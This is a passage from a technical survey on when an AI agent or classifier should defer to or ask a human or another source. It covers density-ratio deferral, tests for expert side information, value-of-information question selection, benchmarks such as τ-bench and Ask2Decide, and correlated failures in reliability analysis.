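*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* gives another way to train the deferral rule for a fixed agent. Every past case gets two weights, $e^{-\ell_A/\gamma}$ and $e^{-\ell_M/\gamma}$, where $\ell_A$ is the agent's loss on the case, $\ell_M$ is the mentor's, and $\gamma$ is a constant. If an error has a loss of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the setting in the main experiments, a correct answer gets a weight of 1 and a wrong one about 0.14. Weighting the cases by the first set gives a distribution made up mostly of cases the agent handles well, and the second set does the same for the mentor. A small model then learns to tell which of the two distributions a case is more likely to come from, and the agent defers if the case is likely enough to come from the mentor's.

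Apart from a constant, the small model estimates the ratio

$$\rho(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell_A/\gamma}\mid x\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell_M/\gamma}\mid x\big]}=\sum_y \tilde P(y\mid x)\,e^{-(\ell_A-\ell_M)/\gamma},\qquad \tilde P(y\mid x)\propto P(y\mid x)\,e^{-\ell_M/\gamma},$$

and a low ratio means the agent should defer. The second form applies when the mentor is another model with a fixed answer for each input. It replaces the ordinary label probabilities with $\tilde P$, which gives more weight to labels on which the mentor does well.

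Suppose a picture has a 60 per cent chance of showing A and a 40 per cent chance of showing B, and the agent would answer A. The reweighting reduces the probability of B to 8 per cent if the mentor would also answer A, and raises it to 83 per cent if the mentor would answer B. The picture is equally ambiguous in both cases, but the mentor is more likely than the agent to be right only in the second.

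However, the reweighted probabilities overstate the accuracy of the mentor, who is wrong 60 per cent of the time in the second case. An agent that compared expected losses under $\tilde P$ would defer when it shouldn't. The density-ratio rule defers less readily. Here the ratio is 0.65/0.48, or about 1.4, so with a threshold of 1 the agent answers for itself. The paper proves that the rule never defers unless an agent comparing expected losses under $\tilde P$ would too.

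The paper also proves that, when all errors count equally, training this way leads to the rule with the lowest expected loss for any fixed penalty on asking. For other losses, the guarantee has an extra error term, which disappears if the inputs determine the losses exactly. The guarantee can therefore be weakest for cases like the bleeding patients, whose inputs don't determine the outcome.

The researchers tested the method on everyday photographs and small medical images, with a larger network as the mentor. On clean data, all the methods did about equally well. When the training data had wrong labels or few examples of some classes, or when the mentor was a specialist, the density-ratio method usually came first or second. Deferring whenever the agent's confidence fell below a threshold did extremely badly with a mentor that specialized in skin lesions. Directly predicting who would be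 right, as Jitkrittum and colleagues had done, worked better than the density-ratio method with that mentor but failed with one that specialized in tissue samples. Both networks received the same images in all these tests, so the results don't show how well the method works when the mentor has side information.

### Does the mentor know something the inputs leave out?

Records can also show whether a mentor has side information. If physicians based their decisions only on the nine variables, plus some random variation, then among patients with identical values for those variables, the decisions would be unrelated to who later needed treatment. Alur and colleagues built a test on this and applied it to 3,617 patients from three hospitals who had stomach or gut bleeding. They counted patients as needing a bed if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home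 and were readmitted within 30 days.

They paired patients who had the same nine variables, then swapped the two admission decisions in each pair with a probability of one half. They repeated this 1,000 times and checked how often the shuffled decisions had as few errors as the real ones. A swap changes the number of errors only if one patient in the pair was admitted and the other wasn't, and only one of them needed a bed. This was true of 44 out of 1,000 pairs, and in 42 of those the physicians had admitted the right patient. If the physicians had used only the nine variables, that result would be as unlikely as getting 42 heads in 44 tosses of a fair coin.

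This is direct evidence that a mentor can know what is noise to an agent. Any model of the nine variables, however complex, has to make the same prediction for both patients in a pair. Its uncertainty about which one needs a bed would therefore count as aleatoric, even though the physicians could often tell.

The test doesn't show that deferring is worthwhile. Physicians admitted 86 per cent of the patients, although only about 42 per cent needed a bed. Their decisions were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a simple rule that admits everyone whose risk score is above 1. With the losses of 10 and 1 used earlier, the average loss is about 0.48 for the physicians and 0.47 for the rule. Alur and colleagues explain that experts can have valuable information and still do worse than an algorithm, because they use the recorded inputs less well or less consistently. An agent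 that combined the physicians' information with the score might do better than either.

The test also assumes that the mentor's decision doesn't affect the outcome. This is less of a problem at these hospitals, where a different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. It is a bigger problem in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which adapts the test to college advisers, whose job is to change what happens to students. If advice helped every student equally, advisers' actions would predict results even if the advisers chose students at random. The paper therefore treats a positive result as necessary but not sufficient for showing that advisers chose well.

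Pairing doesn't work for X-rays, because no two images are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead look for groups of cases that a whole class of models can't tell apart. In such a group $S$, every model $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\big|\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(X),Y\mid X\in S\big)\big|\le\alpha$$

for some small $\alpha$. If the mentor's answers are correlated with the outcomes within the group, the mentor adds something that the models lack. A simple linear formula based on the mentor's answer $m$ then has a lower squared error in that group than any of the models, by at least $4\operatorname{Cov}(Y,m)^2-2\alpha$.

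They tried this with eight algorithms from a public competition on 500 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. Three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms overall. In a group of 148 patients (29.6 per cent), all eight algorithms classified everyone as having the condition, but the radiologists could partly separate the healthy patients from the rest. One radiologist correctly cleared 43 per cent of the healthy patients while recognising 84 per cent of those with the condition.

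The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their advantage came from reading the same inputs better than the model did. A wider model class might have removed that advantage, but it couldn't have removed the physicians' advantage in the bleeding study. The correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, who may make some of the same mistakes.

### Information that changes no decision

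The reported rates imply that 106 of those 148 patients, or 72 per cent, had the condition. The radiologist in the example said "no" to 35 of them, of whom 17 had the condition, so a "no" reduces a patient's chance of having it from 72 to 49 per cent. That is a large reduction, but it is only just enough to change the decision if both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a collapsed lung is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best answer is still "yes".

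*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) measured how often this happens, using a chest X-ray classifier and five radiologists who had each read 500 images for five conditions. For each of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, the majority view of the other four radiologists served as the correct answer. Shah and colleagues estimated how much each radiologist's answer would improve the prediction, and how much the agent would lose by keeping its original decision after hearing that answer. The value of information is this loss averaged over the possible answers.

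They repeated the calculation with three sets of rewards:

| | Errors equally bad | Missed disease 5 times as bad | False alarm 5 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disease needed to answer "yes" | 1/2 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Average correlation between better prediction and better decision | +0.477 | −0.051 | −0.112 |
| Combinations in which the radiologist ever changed a decision | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
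| Strongest disagreements that changed no decision | 11.2% | 28.3% | 97.4% |

The strongest disagreements are the 10% of cases in which the classifier had given the radiologist's answer the lowest probability. The radiologists' knowledge was the same in all three settings. But the classifier rarely gave a disease a probability near 5/6, so in the last setting even a large change in its estimate usually did not change the decision.

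The negative correlations are weaker evidence than the last row. The figure of −0.112 comes from only seven combinations, because the radiologist never changed a decision in the other 18. When Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis with six classifiers and eight radiologists, the average in the middle setting was +0.196. The correlation was still highest when errors were equally bad and lowest when false alarms were worse.

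They then asked which cases a hospital should send to a radiologist if it can't send them all. Each method below ranked the cases before anyone knew the radiologist's answer. The table shows the gain in average reward per case from reviewing the top 20 per cent. A correct answer earned 1, or 5 if it avoided the worse kind of error.

| Ranking by | Errors equally bad | Missed disease worse | False alarm worse |
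|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of asking | 0.164 | 0.191 | 0.003 |
| Closeness of the agent's estimate to the decision threshold | 0.144 | 0.189 | 0.003 |
| Entropy of the agent's prediction | 0.144 | 0.149 | 0.000 |
| Expected improvement in the prediction | 0.092 | 0.129 | 0.000 |
| Learned deferral, logistic model | 0.070 | 0.188 | 0.002 |
| Learned deferral, small decision tree | 0.152 | 0.186 | 0.002 |
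| Random choice | 0.076 | 0.109 | 0.001 |

When errors were equally bad, ranking cases by the estimated value of asking beat ranking them by closeness to the threshold in 22 of the 25 combinations. In the other settings the two were nearly tied, so an agent that knew the stakes and its own estimate had little to gain from modelling the radiologist. Ranking by how much the radiologist would improve the prediction was much worse in the first two settings, even though this quantity is the closest to what the tests for side information detect.

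The gains would probably be smaller with a better classifier. Reviewing a random 20 per cent of cases raised accuracy by almost 8 percentage points, so this classifier made many mistakes. Shah and colleagues found that, with highly accurate classifiers of everyday photographs, at least 94 per cent of the strongest disagreements changed no decision in any setting.

The method also depends on knowing the losses. When Shah and colleagues ranked cases as if all errors were equally bad, although missing a disease was five times as bad, none of the cases in their top 20 per cent should have been there. The hospital would still have got about two thirds of the possible gain, but a random choice would have given only slightly less.

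### Using the mentor's answer as an input

In the review tests, the agent combined the radiologist's answer with its own estimate. Pugnana and colleagues recommend this instead of handing over the decision. They train one model on the ordinary inputs and another on those inputs plus the mentor's answer. When the second model's expected loss is sufficiently lower, the agent asks the mentor.

They tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each of which at least three physicians had checked for four conditions. When the agent received only a verdict of healthy or unhealthy, combining was no better than handing over. Combining was up to about 5 per cent more accurate than handing over when the agent instead received the share of physicians who saw each condition. A single physician might not be able to provide that share, since it reflects the views of several people. The agent also had to ask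 about at least 95 per cent of the images before it did better than both the physicians and the machine alone.

How a designer trains the two models also matters. When Pugnana and colleagues trained the model that receives the mentor's answer before the other model, with no penalty for asking questions, the agent relied too much on the mentor and learned to do little on its own. Adding a penalty for each question during training increased the agent's accuracy by up to 16 per cent in tests where it could ask about only a tenth of the images.

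### Few records, changing mentors and new kinds of case

The main practical obstacle is getting enough of the mentor's answers. In the review tests, Shah and colleagues trained the learned deferral rules on only 280 cases at a time. With equal errors, the logistic version did slightly worse than choosing at random, but a small decision tree trained on the same cases did almost as well as the best method.

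Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, compared standard learned methods with a rule that needs no training. Under this rule, the program lists the answers it can't rule out at a chosen level of confidence. If only one is left, it gives that answer. Otherwise it passes the case to the expert with the best record of telling the remaining answers apart. The rule used 840 labels from each expert for pictures of skin lesions, compared with 8,000 for the learned methods, and 1,500 for everyday photographs, compared with 50,000. It was the most accurate method for skin lesions with two of three networks, and on average within 0.3 percentage points of the best method for photographs.

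On the photographs, the strongest learned method needed somewhere between 11,400 and 17,700 labels per expert before it reliably beat the simpler rule. But the simpler rule assumes that an expert is equally good at all cases with the same correct answer, so it would not detect that a physician does especially well with patients on blood thinners. Also, many of the experts' answers in these tests were simulated.

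Mentors also change. They get tired, improve with practice or leave, and a rule trained on last year's physicians may be wrong about this year's. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study an agent that keeps learning while mentors come and go. It finds out only how its chosen option turned out, so if it acts alone, it doesn't learn whether a mentor would have been right. To avoid ignoring a mentor who has improved, it sometimes picks an option at random.

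Dang and colleagues prove that after $T$ decisions, this agent's total extra loss compared with the best fixed rule grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, this bound averages 0.1 per decision after a thousand decisions and 0.01 after a million, but many mentors see far fewer than a million cases. The proof assumes a linear rule and a stable relationship between the inputs and the correct answers.

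The mentor's loss is harder to estimate for new kinds of cases, because the records may contain nothing similar. The agent then has to guess the mentor's loss, just as it has to guess its own. A designer may still know something useful about the mentor, for example that the physician can examine the patient.

Estimating the epistemic part of the agent's uncertainty requires no records of the mentor's answers, which is an advantage when a system is new. But that estimate depends on the model and doesn't show what a particular mentor knows. An estimate of the mentor's loss can also be badly wrong, but the hospital can check it by sending a random sample of patients to a physician and comparing the physician's average loss with the prediction. If two teams make the same predictions but divide the uncertainty differently into aleatoric and epistemic parts, nobody can use this kind of check to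 tell which division is right.

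## Choosing whom to ask

So far the agent has had one mentor and only had to decide whether to ask, but many agents have several sources with different information. A passenger who asks an airline's agent for a "later" flight knows whether that means this evening or next week. The airline's database shows which flights have seats and whether the ticket can be changed. If the agent asks the wrong source, it wastes a question. This is the best practical reason to divide the agent's uncertainty in some way, because a single number for how unsure it is doesn't indicate which source to ask.

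### Asking the user or checking the records

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, built a system called PROUR that chooses at each step between acting, asking the user, and checking the company's records and rules. A language model first makes five independent guesses at what the user wants. For each guess, it proposes four possible next actions, such as a database query or a change to an order. It then scores all the proposed actions under every guess, which gives five probability distributions over the next action $a$. If $g$ stands for the guess, the total uncertainty about the action is

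$$H(a)=\underbrace{I(a;g)}_{\text{"aleatoric"}}+\underbrace{H(a\mid g)}_{\text{"epistemic"}}.$$

The "aleatoric" term is large when different guesses about the user's goal lead to different actions. If it is above 0.25, PROUR asks the user. The "epistemic" term is the average uncertainty that remains once the goal is fixed. If only this term is above its threshold, 0.20, PROUR checks the records. If neither term is above its threshold, PROUR acts. It checks the aleatoric term first because the right database query may depend on what the user wants.

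This is the entropy formula from earlier with the labels reversed. In the usual version, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and the mutual information is the epistemic part. PROUR replaces the parameters with the user's goal and calls the mutual information aleatoric. Suppose "later" is equally likely to mean this evening or next week, and the agent would know exactly which flight to book in either case. The mutual information is then one bit and the other term is zero. This is mathematically the same as the trick coin with two heads or two tails, except that the coin's uncertainty was classed as entirely epistemic and PROUR classes this uncertainty as entirely aleatoric.

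Li and colleagues say they use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" only to label where the missing information is. PROUR labels uncertainty about what the passenger meant as aleatoric, which is supposed to mean irreducible, but the passenger can remove it in one reply. An agent that used these labels and deferred only on epistemic uncertainty would book a flight without asking. PROUR avoids this mistake because its designers know that users can explain their own goals, and it would behave the same way if they swapped the two names.

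The "epistemic" label has a problem too. To set the thresholds, Li and colleagues labelled 240 decisions using a written rubric. The rubric classifies a customer's email address or order number as epistemic because it is a concrete fact, and PROUR takes epistemic questions to the records. But a database can't tell which customer is typing, so the customer may have to supply the email address. (PROUR can recover from this, because it can still ask for the address in an ordinary reply.)

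### How much the split contributes

Li and colleagues tested PROUR on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. They first sorted 19,022 steps from existing transcripts by the kind of information that was uncertain. In 89.1 per cent of them, the agent could have found the answer in the records, the rules or the earlier conversation, or calculated it. The other 10.9 per cent concerned what the user wanted. About a third of all the steps involved identifying things such as the customer or the booking, so the share that depended on the user may be higher if customers had to supply some of those details.

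They compared PROUR with five earlier methods, all running on the same small language model. Ask-before-Plan, IG-clarifier and SAGE-Agent ask the user questions, SABER asks for the user's consent before changing anything, and VerifiAgent checks its work with tools. They also tested three altered versions of PROUR. Two could each consult only one source, and the third, a prompted router, replaced the formula with a language model that chose the next step directly. The table shows the percentage of tasks each method completed.

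| Method | Shop | Airline | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 16.8 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Ask-before-Plan | 23.2 | 24.0 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| IG-clarifier | 21.7 | 24.0 | 22.9 | 23.6 |
| SAGE-Agent | 18.3 | 24.0 | 21.1 | 34.5 |
| SABER | 21.7 | 20.0 | 20.9 | 34.4 |
| VerifiAgent | 19.1 | 26.0 | 22.6 | 43.0 |
| PROUR, user only | 24.3 | 26.0 | 25.2 | 23.2 |
| PROUR, records only | 15.7 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 30.7 |
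| Prompted router | 23.5 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 27.0 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 21.3 |

PROUR, which uses both sources, beat the best earlier method by 4.6 percentage points and took about two fewer steps. On τ³-bench, a newer version of τ-bench that also includes a telecoms company, it completed 29.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 27.2 per cent for VerifiAgent, the best earlier method there. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, as the agent, PROUR raised success on τ-bench from 37.1 to 48.2 per cent.

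The prompted router is the best test of whether the split is needed, because its instructions don't mention aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. They tell the model to ask the user for information only the user can give, and to look up anything it can find in the records. The prompted router achieved a little over three quarters of PROUR's improvement over the basic agent on both τ-bench and τ³-bench. On the τ³-bench airline tasks it did better than PROUR, by 36 to 30 per cent. The gap between the two on τ-bench is about four of the 115 shop tasks and less than one of the 50 airline tasks. Training the small model that writes PROUR's questions made a bigger difference. With an untrained model of the same size, average success fell from 28.2 to 22.5 per cent.

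On 240 airline decisions, PROUR scored 74 and the prompted router 54 on a 0-to-100 measure of how accurately each picked the right source. However, the correct answers came from the same rubric that Li and colleagues had used to tune PROUR's thresholds. If the prompted router followed its instructions and asked the user for an email address, the rubric would count that as an error. The thresholds also depend on the model. When Li and colleagues switched to GLM-4-32B, setting new thresholds for it raised success from 33.3 to 37.0 per cent.

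Lin and colleagues recommend clarification for ambiguity and retrieval or deferral for missing facts. They argue that a method that gives only one number for uncertainty can't identify the right response. But they also describe a problem with the usual formula, which measures epistemic uncertainty as mutual information. A deployed language model normally has a single set of parameters, and if an engineer treats those parameters as certain, the mutual information is zero. All the uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, even when the model lacks a fact. An agent that relied on this label would take every question to the user.

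Lin and colleagues add three more sources of uncertainty for agents, each with its own remedy. If a tool is unreliable, the agent can repeat the query or check another source. If an early error has affected later steps, it can go back and replan. If several agents agree only because they share faults, the system can weigh their claims or keep a dissenting view. They note that an unreliable tool blurs the line between the two kinds of uncertainty, because its noise seems aleatoric at the time but another query may reduce it. Their scheme now has five sources and five remedies, which makes it closer to a list of what can help than to a two-way split.

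### Choosing questions by their value

Lin and colleagues also discuss a proposal to estimate how much each intervention would improve the outcome compared with carrying on. Two conversations may be equally likely to fail, but a quick question might prevent the failure in only one of them. This is the value-of-information rule derived earlier, and it doesn't require labeling the uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic.

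Besides the guessing games described earlier, Dong and colleagues tested the rule on a flight task and a shopping task. In the flight task, the agent saw a customer's choices from five earlier rounds and had to predict which of three new flights the customer would prefer. It could first ask about features such as price and number of stops. In the shopping task, they removed details from the requests. The agent might know only that the user wanted a T-shirt, and would have to decide whether to ask about size, colour or brand.

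They also varied the penalty for each question in the guessing games, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each penalty, the table compares the value-of-information agent's score with that of the best alternative, which they found by trying nine settings.

| Penalty per question | Best alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
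| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

At the highest penalty, the best policy was to ask nothing. An agent with accurate probabilities asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty, so on average it should do no worse than if it asked nothing. The negative score suggests that the agent overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much.

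Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add the possibility that the user will correct a mistake without being asked. Their system, REVOIR, keeps a weighted list of things the user might mean and simulates the user's reply for each one. It then compares the expected result of asking first with that of acting now. If the user can easily correct a mistake, acting also provides information, which makes asking less worthwhile.

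A test of REVOIR used ambiguous questions with several possible answers, and language models simulated the users. One alternative method picked the questions that would most reduce entropy about the user's meaning, and another kept asking until the entropy was low enough. With GPT-5.4-mini, both were almost as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

In a second test, the agent cooked meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an agent that always asked.

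When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct wrong answers, REVOIR was the only method they compared that reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Giving an ordinary agent more time to reason didn't have the same effect. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at reasoning-effort settings above low, and its accuracy did not consistently improve.

### How well current agents find the facts that matter

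In Ask2Decide, a benchmark of planning tasks built by Tang and colleagues, the agent doesn't have to choose whom to ask, because a single simulated operator holds all the missing facts. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking whether there are "any other constraints" reveals nothing.

In one task, the agent plans a blend of sweets, and the recorded prices of glucose syrup and maltose are both out of date. Both current prices lower the best possible profit, but only the maltose price changes the best blend. Asking about glucose syrup would therefore improve the agent's profit forecast but not its plan.

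The table shows results for four current models. The loss runs from 0 for an optimal plan to 1 for one that can't be carried out. Twins are the look-alike facts that don't affect the best plan.

| Model | First plans that can't be carried out | Average loss, facts missing | Average loss, all facts given | Relevant facts asked about | Twins asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 39% | 27% |
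| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 2% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol plans very well when it has all the facts, so nearly all of its loss comes from facts it failed to find out. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. The other three models asked about relevant facts only 5 to 12 percentage points more often than about twins, and on one group of larger tasks, two of them asked about twins slightly more often. Labeling the uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic wouldn't have helped, because it is equally epistemic for relevant facts and twins.

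Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 per cent of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated user did this in only 7 per cent of replies. An agent that relies on users to correct it, as REVOIR sometimes does, could therefore overestimate how often they will do so if its model of the user is too helpful.

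### What to tell the mentor

The clinician survey by LaRocco and colleagues offers different evidence for the split. Prescribers compared the two cases described earlier, one aleatoric (several reasonable drugs) and one epistemic (few similar patients in the training data), although the survey didn't use those words. The agent had already sent both cases for review because its confidence was low.

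Of the clinicians who answered, 59.8 per cent said the two cases needed a fundamentally different approach to the review, and another 9.8 per cent saw minor differences. A further 22.7 per cent would approach both in the same way, and 7.6 per cent were unsure. Their preferences for what the screen should show also changed:

| Preferred display | Several reasonable drugs | Few similar patients |
|---|---|---|
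| Competing drugs, with the agent's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Fewer than half of the clinicians wanted the agent to withhold its suggestions, even when it had seen few similar patients. The survey measured their preferences and did not test which display leads to better prescriptions. Most respondents came from one university hospital system.

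In both cases the agent had already deferred, so these answers are about what to tell the mentor. The agent can also explain why it deferred without splitting its entropy into "aleatoric" and "epistemic" parts. "The guidelines support three drugs" and "the training data include only four similar patients" are more informative than those labels, and the clinician can use them directly.

What the agent tells the mentor can still affect whether the agent should defer. Suppose acting alone has an expected loss of 4 and asking adds 1 to the loss. A clinician who sees only the patient's data has an expected loss of 2, so deferring is better, with a total expected loss of 3. If the screen also shows a poor recommendation that raises the clinician's expected loss to 3.5, the total is 4.5 and the agent should act alone. A hospital should therefore choose the display first and estimate the clinician's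 loss with that display in use.

### A record of who can resolve what

An agent can choose between sources by using the value-of-information rule for each of them. Let $V(q)$ be the expected fall in loss from knowing the answer to question $q$, let $r_j(q)$ be the chance that source $j$ can answer it, and let $c_j$ be the cost of asking that source. If a source either answers correctly or admits that it doesn't know, the net value of asking it is

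$$r_j(q)\,V(q)-c_j.$$

The agent asks the source with the highest net value, or acts without asking if no source has a net value above zero. In the example of the passenger who wants a later flight, suppose that every answer would be worth 5, asking the passenger subtracts 1, and querying the database subtracts 0.1. In the table, the storm's label follows ordinary usage, and the other three follow Li and colleagues' rubric.

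| Question | Label | Passenger can answer | Database can answer | Net value: passenger | Net value: database | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does "later" mean? | Aleatoric | 100% | 0% | 4 | −0.1 | Ask passenger |
| Will a storm delay the new flight? | Aleatoric | 0% | 0% | −1 | −0.1 | Act |
| Can the ticket be changed? | Epistemic | 20% | 100% | 0 | 4.9 | Query database |
| What is the passenger's email address? | Epistemic | 100% | 0% | 4 | −0.1 | Ask passenger |

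The two aleatoric questions have different best choices, and so do the two epistemic ones, so the agent can't choose correctly from the labels alone. It can calculate the best choice from the chances, values and costs, and this calculation also accounts for stakes. PROUR uses the same thresholds for choosing a seat and for cancelling a non-refundable ticket, but $V(q)$ is much larger for the cancellation.

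A designer can fill in much of this record in advance, since a database has a known list of fields and people usually know what they want. The agent can learn the rest from logs, the same way it estimates one mentor's accuracy. The record should also include how often each source is wrong. In one Ask2Decide task, the records list a vehicle's return time as 11:40, but the operator knows that today it must be back by 10:00. A return time is a concrete fact, so an agent that followed the rubric would check the records and get the wrong time.

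An agent has to consider permission separately, because correctly guessing what a user wants doesn't authorise it to act. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected value of staying silent, asking, assisting and acting, but only among actions the user has authorised. An agent that is 99 per cent sure a passenger would agree to a cancellation fee still has to get the passenger's consent.

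PROUR's calculation could help an agent use such a record. It estimates how much the choice of next action depends on the user's goal by fixing that goal and measuring how much uncertainty about the action remains. An agent could do the same with any other unknown, such as the fare rules, and then look up who can resolve it. This sorts uncertainty by what is unknown, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether the uncertainty is due to chance or missing knowledge.

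None of these experiments compares PROUR with an agent that estimates the value of asking each of several sources. SAGE-Agent comes closest because it picks the question with the highest expected value, but it can ask only the user. It completed 21.1 per cent of the τ-bench tasks, fewer than the prompted router, which did not estimate the value of asking but could use both sources.

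## Decisions that repeat or share a cause

An agent that makes a single decision needs only the mean of an unknown probability. But many agents make the same kind of decision hundreds of times, or rely on several parts that could all fail for the same reason. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen think the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty matters mainly because of cases like these. When several events depend on the same unknown quantity, each is evidence about the others, so they are statistically dependent. An engineer who models the unknown quantity as chance may miss this dependence. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's paper demonstrates the effect on systems with several components and on reliability over time.

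### Three safeguards

Suppose a plant has three safeguards, each of which fails in an emergency with a probability of 0.1. If the engineers know this rate and the failures are independent, all three fail with a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001. Now suppose the safeguards all have the same new design, which may be flawed. The engineers think it equally likely that every safeguard has a failure rate of 0 and that every safeguard has a rate of 0.2. The mean rate is still 0.1, but the probability that all three fail is now

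$$\tfrac12\times 0^3+\tfrac12\times 0.2^3=0.004.$$

The probability of at least one failure falls from 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 to ½ × (1 − 0.8³) = 0.244. The expected number of failures is 0.3 in both cases. The shared unknown makes failures more likely to occur together, so the plant is more likely to have either no failures or three.

This can help or hurt, depending on the system. Engineers call a system parallel if it fails only when all its parts fail, and series if it fails when any part does. As TU Delft's *System Reliability* explains, positive dependence makes a parallel system more likely to fail. The shared design therefore makes the three safeguards worse as backups, though it would make them more reliable as a system if all three had to work.

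This can change whether an agent should ask for help. Suppose an agent must decide whether to keep the plant running through a storm that will test all three safeguards. Shutting down means a loss of 2, and running the plant means a loss of 1,000 if all three fail. With the known rate, running the plant has an expected loss of 1, so the agent should keep it running. With the shared unknown, the expected loss is 4, so an agent with nobody to ask should shut the plant down. An inspector who could recognise the flaw would let the agent run the plant safely half the time and shut it down the other half, for an expected loss of 1. The agent should therefore call the inspector if calling adds less than 1 to the loss. An agent that cubed the mean rate would keep the plant running and never call.

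### Shared unknowns and shared chance

The safeguards seem to support splitting uncertainty into two kinds, because the engineers have epistemic uncertainty about the new design and none about the known rate. But epistemic uncertainty can exist without dependence, and dependence can come from chance:

| Safeguards | All three fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Known rate of 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.271 |
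| One new design for all three, with a rate of 0 or 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.244 |
| Three unrelated new designs, each with a rate of 0 or 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| Known design, with a rate of 0.2 on humid days and 0 on dry days | 0.004 | 0.244 |

With three unrelated designs, the engineers know as little about each safeguard as they do with one new design, but the failures are independent, so the probabilities are the same as for a known rate. With the known design, the engineers attribute the weather to chance (half the days are humid), yet the failures bunch together exactly as they do with one new design. The analyst therefore has to record which events share a cause.

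The label can still be a useful reminder that components share an unknown rate. Engineers usually model chance with a separate draw for each component, but use one value of an unknown rate for all of them. If they label the rate as aleatory, they may draw it separately for each component and lose the dependence between components. The weld test described earlier is consistent with this, since changing the labels had almost no effect on the pooled results because each simulated pressure belonged to a single weld.

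The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, covers this problem in its guidance on reactor risk studies. Analysts often estimate the failure rates of similar components from the same data, so an estimate that is too low for one pump is too low for the others as well. The NRC calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation and warns that leaving it out underestimates the average risk. If two pumps have the same unknown rate $\alpha$, with mean $\bar\alpha$, they both fail with a probability of

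$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2]=\bar\alpha^2+\operatorname{Var}(\alpha).$$

An analyst who leaves out the correlation gets only $\bar\alpha^2$, which is 0.01 instead of 0.02 for a rate of 0 or 0.2. Analysts also drop combinations of failures that seem too rare to matter, so an underestimate may lead them to drop one that does matter.

Wilson and Hunt (2000) think analysts apply this correction too widely. They argue that treating two components as correlated because their failure rates come from the same distribution gives an overly cautious answer, and that assuming no correlation is more realistic. Assuming no correlation is reasonable for pumps that each have their own rate, as with the three unrelated designs, even if a single database describes how the rates vary, but it would be a mistake for pumps that might have the same flaw.

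Failures of many components are partly correlated. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026), in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis*, let components share part of their aleatory uncertainty and part of their epistemic uncertainty. In one example, a system has two identical tanks near each other and fails only if an earthquake destroys both. Each tank has an even chance of surviving shaking of 0.7 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. On a logarithmic scale, the uncertainty about each tank's capacity has an aleatory standard deviation of 0.20 and an epistemic standard deviation of 0.30. The tanks share some of each kind of uncertainty because they respond to similar shaking and because the analyst used the same method to calculate both capacities. Each shared part has a standard deviation of 0.15.

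The correlation between the two capacities is then

$$\frac{0.15^2+0.15^2}{0.20^2+0.30^2}\approx 0.35,$$

which gives a 31 per cent chance that shaking of 0.7 g destroys both tanks. If the failures were independent, the chance would be 25 per cent. An analyst who counted only the shared epistemic part would get 28 per cent and miss about half of the effect. The two shared parts enter the formula in the same way, so exchanging their labels wouldn't change the answer.

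Korlapati and colleagues also criticise letting the weakest component represent a whole group, which assumes that the others fail only when it does. They found that this can underestimate the risk when the components are about equally strong and any one failure matters. For the two tanks, this method gives a 50 per cent chance that shaking of 0.7 g destroys at least one, whereas the partial correlation gives 69 per cent.

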